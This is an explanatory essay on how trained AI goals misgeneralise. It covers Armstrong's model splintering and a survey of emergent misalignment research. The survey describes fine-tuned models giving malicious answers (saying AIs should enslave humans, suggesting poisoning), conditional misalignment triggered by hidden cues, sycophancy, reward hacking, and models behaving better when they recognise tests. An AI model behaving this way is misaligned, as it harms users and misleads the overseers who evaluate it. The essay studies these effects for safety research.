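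The original proposal would have failed even with a perfect smile detector. A sufficiently powerful machine could fix people's faces in permanent smiles, which would be real human smiles by any definition. The machine would have learned the concept of a smile correctly, and the fault would lie in using smiles as a proxy for happiness.

### When features come apart

Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on AI safety at Oxford, calls the general problem model splintering. It happens when the features or concepts behind a goal stop fitting together under a new model of the world. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AXRP podcast interview, he gives the example of an AI that learns from pictures of people. Pictures of smiling faces have "happy" written on them, all the others have "sad", and the AI earns reward for the happy pictures. Later it gains the ability to change the text.

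Let smile be 1 for a smiling face and 0 otherwise, and let text be 1 for "happy" and 0 for "sad". The reward could be

w × smile + (1 − w) × text

for any w between 0 and 1. In training the two features always agree, so every value of w gives the same reward to every picture. But an unsmiling face with "happy" written on it is worth 1 − w, which could be nothing or as much as a real smile. The old reward has splintered into many, and the training data do not favour any of them.

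Many changes of model don't cause this kind of damage. A car painted a new colour is obviously still a car. But other concepts, such as the everyday idea of temperature, split when the model changes. That idea has split into at least two, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold, and anyone with a goal stated in terms of the old idea would have to choose between them.

Armstrong's remedy is concept extrapolation, which means deliberately extending a goal when the model behind it changes. When the AI finds that two features no longer correlate, it generates several candidate versions of its reward. Classifiers trained to disagree similarly give a designer several rules to choose from. The AI could then ask a person which version is right, or act cautiously until it knows.

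Generating the candidates requires some judgement. If one handwritten zero sits above another, people see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But each curve of each digit could also be a feature, so there are hundreds of possible rules. Armstrong suggests using unlabelled data to narrow them down. If new pictures show a zero above a one, the useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit", but pictures of digits with their left and right halves swapped would make other candidates useful.

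The proposal does not specify how to choose among the candidates. Armstrong lists human feedback, the simplest extension, people's particular values, and people's views about how their values should change, and says nobody yet knows which would work best. His mathematical framework can describe both worlds where extrapolation succeeds and worlds where it fails because there are too many options and the consequences of a wrong choice are too severe. He regards the question as more experimental than theoretical.

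One of the candidate hypotheses will always be bad. If an AI learns from videos of happy people, for example, the hypothesis that its task is to produce such videos fits the data perfectly. Armstrong believes a system with a good model of the world could rule this out fairly easily, and that the next-best hypothesis would concern the happiness of real people, but he says in the AXRP interview that he has not proved it. The remedy also depends on the AI noticing the split before it acts, and no measure of uncertainty is guaranteed to catch every dangerous case.

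### The analogy with evolution

Writers on AI risk often cite evolution as a case where learned proxies have already failed. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. It produced people who want sweet food and sex, which were correlated with survival and reproduction in ancestral conditions, but hardly anyone who wants to spread their genes for its own sake. Sugar is now cheap enough to be eaten in unhealthy amounts, and contraception lets people have sex without reproducing. Understanding what selection favoured does not make people want it. In the analogy, selection corresponds to training, reproduction to the training objective, and human desires to the goals that an AI ends up with.

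One objection is that natural selection changes genes, which build a brain that then does most of its learning during life, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts the parameters that produce a network's behaviour. On this view, a person's upbringing resembles training more closely than evolution does, and children do often acquire roughly the values that their parents and neighbours reward.

Another objection is that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have given them a desire for it. A language model, by contrast, has read about whatever its designers want before they start rewarding it. Evolution also had no designer to notice that sweetness was a poor guide and add counterexamples, as researchers did by moving the coin in CoinRun. It is also debatable how badly the proxies failed, since there are more than eight billion people and most parents still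 care a great deal about their children.

The objections weaken the evolutionary analogy as a forecast, but they don't refute the more modest conclusion that optimising hard for one outcome can produce a capable agent that pursues something else. The coin experiments show this directly in trained networks, so the conclusion no longer depends on evolution. Contraception is still a useful example of how an agent's own inventions can break a correlation that had held throughout its history.

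### Whether having the concept is enough

Critics of the smiling-faces argument reply that language models have made it outdated. A model trained on a vast range of human writing has learned about happiness from novels, medical advice and arguments about ethics, as well as from faces. It can explain why a warehouse of smiling dolls contains no happy people. Further training only has to pick out a concept the model already has, so the designer doesn't have to convey the whole concept through a few labelled pictures.

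The usual counter-reply is that a model can represent a concept without being motivated by it. A novelist can write a convincing murderer, and a model that can describe kindness can also describe cruelty. Training rewards whatever graders approve of, and a model that understands people will also have a good concept of what graders approve of. Suppose graders compare 1,000 pairs of answers and choose the worse one 50 times. A model that always picks the better answer agrees with them 950 times, while a model that predicts their approval can agree all 1,000 times. If the graders made no mistakes, the comparisons would not distinguish the two models. Sycophancy suggests that the difference between giving better answers and winning approval matters in practice.

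In 2004, Hibbard proposed a revision in which people's expressions of agreement would help define happiness. Yudkowsky made a similar point about this revision, arguing that a powerful machine could then manufacture things that resemble people agreeing.

Argument alone cannot show which of the available concepts training will strengthen. In a language model, this probably depends partly on which concepts appeared together in the training text. If careless advice, contempt and cruelty tend to come from the same characters, rewarding one of them might bring out the others.

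### Insecure code and malicious answers

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found such an effect by accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o, which powered most versions of ChatGPT at the time, on 6,000 requests for code paired with answers that contained security flaws. Nothing in the data labelled the code as insecure. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It said that AIs should enslave humans and suggested antifreeze muffins to someone tired of her husband. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

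The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected group of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger group. The original GPT-4o almost never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect at lower rates, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when the question asked for code. Models trained to stop refusing dangerous requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often, so being less likely to refuse does not explain the result.

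The original team also ran two more informative controls, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but had users ask for them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither set made models broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The teaching set had the same insecure answers as the original, so the stated purpose must have changed what the model learned from them.

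The fine-tuned model also rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its alignment at 40. These ratings are weak evidence about what goes on inside the model, but they fit the counter-reply about concepts, because the model could still apply the standard to itself even though its answers did not meet it.

### What training strengthened

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the effect with incorrect advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than blatantly wrong advice. Reinforcement learning also produced misalignment when the grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward carries far less information than a written answer, which suggests that the model already had some broad pattern that was easy to strengthen.

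Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One of these, the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They suggest that the model learned many characters from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning strengthened the ones most likely to give bad answers, along with the rest of those characters' behaviour.

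A small calculation shows why the stated purpose could matter on this account. Suppose the model starts with odds of 999 to 1 that an author is careful rather than malicious. Careful authors leave an unannounced flaw in 2% of programs, and malicious ones put a flaw in 50%. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by 25, so after three of them the author is malicious with 94% probability. If the user asked for a flawed program, both kinds of author would supply one, and the odds would not change.

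This is only an illustration, since fine-tuning does not literally apply Bayes' rule. It also leaves out a third possibility, an author who writes insecure code but is otherwise decent, which would fit all 6,000 examples just as well. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment. If they are right, this is another case where several rules fit the data and training reaches one of them more easily.

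*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow fine-tuning makes a model misaligned by eroding its existing safety training. Erosion may be part of the cause, but it can't be the whole cause. Wang and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model adopts a generally evil character. They measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the data drew more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Models that were simply instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern.

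The correlation is less precise than it looks, because it compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and uses the network layer that gave the best result. But other tests support the conclusion that the details of the training data matter. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average while keeping the content. In one model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing the internal direction associated with its own misalignment lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction found in a version fine-tuned on insecure code instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

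*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that misalignment was broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would bring it out. The two accounts may be compatible, since fine-tuning could strengthen a set of malicious characters and also tie them to prompts that resemble the training data. A single switch from good to evil would not easily explain these results.

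Misalignment is also hard to capture in a single overall rate. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with almost the same overall rate could differ greatly in what they did wrong. Training on matched sets of good answers caused almost no misalignment, so the questions alone did not explain the effect. However, they trained each model only once on each dataset, and they regard the cause of such broad generalisation as still open.

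It is also unclear how deep the change goes. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated misalignment in GPT-4o by training it further on about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery but traces much of it to differences in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

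### When the training context becomes a cue

A model can also pass the usual tests but still misbehave in situations that resemble its training, which Dubiński and colleagues call conditional misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

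The table shows how often other models gave misaligned answers. For the first three, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python code. For the last, it was a statement that the answer was for a class.

| Model and training | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
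| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary chats | Near zero | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing in good data hid most of the problem, while training on good data afterwards removed nearly all of it. The last row qualifies the result of the original teaching control, because stating a teaching purpose did not make the insecure answers harmless for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o, trained on the same teaching data, gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time when the cue was present.

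Some developers use the effect of context deliberately, through inoculation prompting. They add a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, then leave the request out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that the request already makes the bad answers likely, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves in general.

Adding an instruction during training can suppress a trait when later prompts lack that instruction, but the trait can return when they contain it or something like it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, all in a distinctive format, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The model then gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used that format. Adding a training instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing brought the rate close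 to zero in most training runs. But the rate rose to nearly 100% when the test prompt included the same instruction, and was still substantial when the prompt said *never* to adopt an unexpected character.

The model seems to have learned to misbehave when the wording appears, largely regardless of its meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result for an invented word. Negating the instruction often still brought out the bad behaviour, though results varied widely between runs. These cues are ordinary spurious features. Although a fishing trip does not make bad advice appropriate, fish and poison always appeared together in the training data.

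Conditional misalignment was weaker when the model learned from answers it had generated itself. In a test with deliberately false trivia answers, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when the exact training instruction was repeated, compared with 21.6% when another model had supplied the training answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it.

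### Good traits that generalise together

If bad traits come as a group, good ones might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote criteria for 15 traits, such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction, and generated realistic conversations that made those traits hard to maintain. These conversations replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run, and a comparison model had the same amount of training on standard data alone.

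The model trained on good traits did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The difference was statistically significant on 33 of them, with 30 gains and three losses. In a stricter test, the added conversations were only about health, and the resulting model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

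The improvement depended on the reward. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations. Refusals explain some of the gain, since the share of refused requests on the alignment evaluations rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. But on questions that both models answered, the model trained on good traits still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. Its refusals in everyday chat also rose, from 1.5% to 2.7%.

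A model that recognised tests and behaved better in them would also score well. Sixteen of the evaluations used prompts from real use, and the model improved on 14 of these, though by only 3.6 points on average. Across a range of OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average rank correlation of 0.11, so good behaviour is far from a single trait. The evaluations, like the training, also depend on graders' judgements. The results show that approved behaviour spreads to new subjects, but they don't fully establish whether the model cares about honesty or has only learned what graders count as honest.

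The good traits also seemed to resist later damage. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that any long run of reinforcement learning might have provided some of this protection.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, found a similar spread in a much smaller model, Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned it on safe responses to requests from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts, and it became safer in general, including in categories they had filtered out of the data. The responses were guided by one of four sets of principles, three based on ethical theories and one on serving humanity, and the model also took on views that matched the set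 it had learned from.

They connect this to Goodman's riddle. Just as "green" extends to new emeralds better than "grue", some ethical outlooks may extend to new situations better than others because the model learned them more fully from its pretraining text. The four sets ranked differently after narrow training than after training on every category, so a developer who chose among them by ordinary safety scores could pick one that generalises less well.
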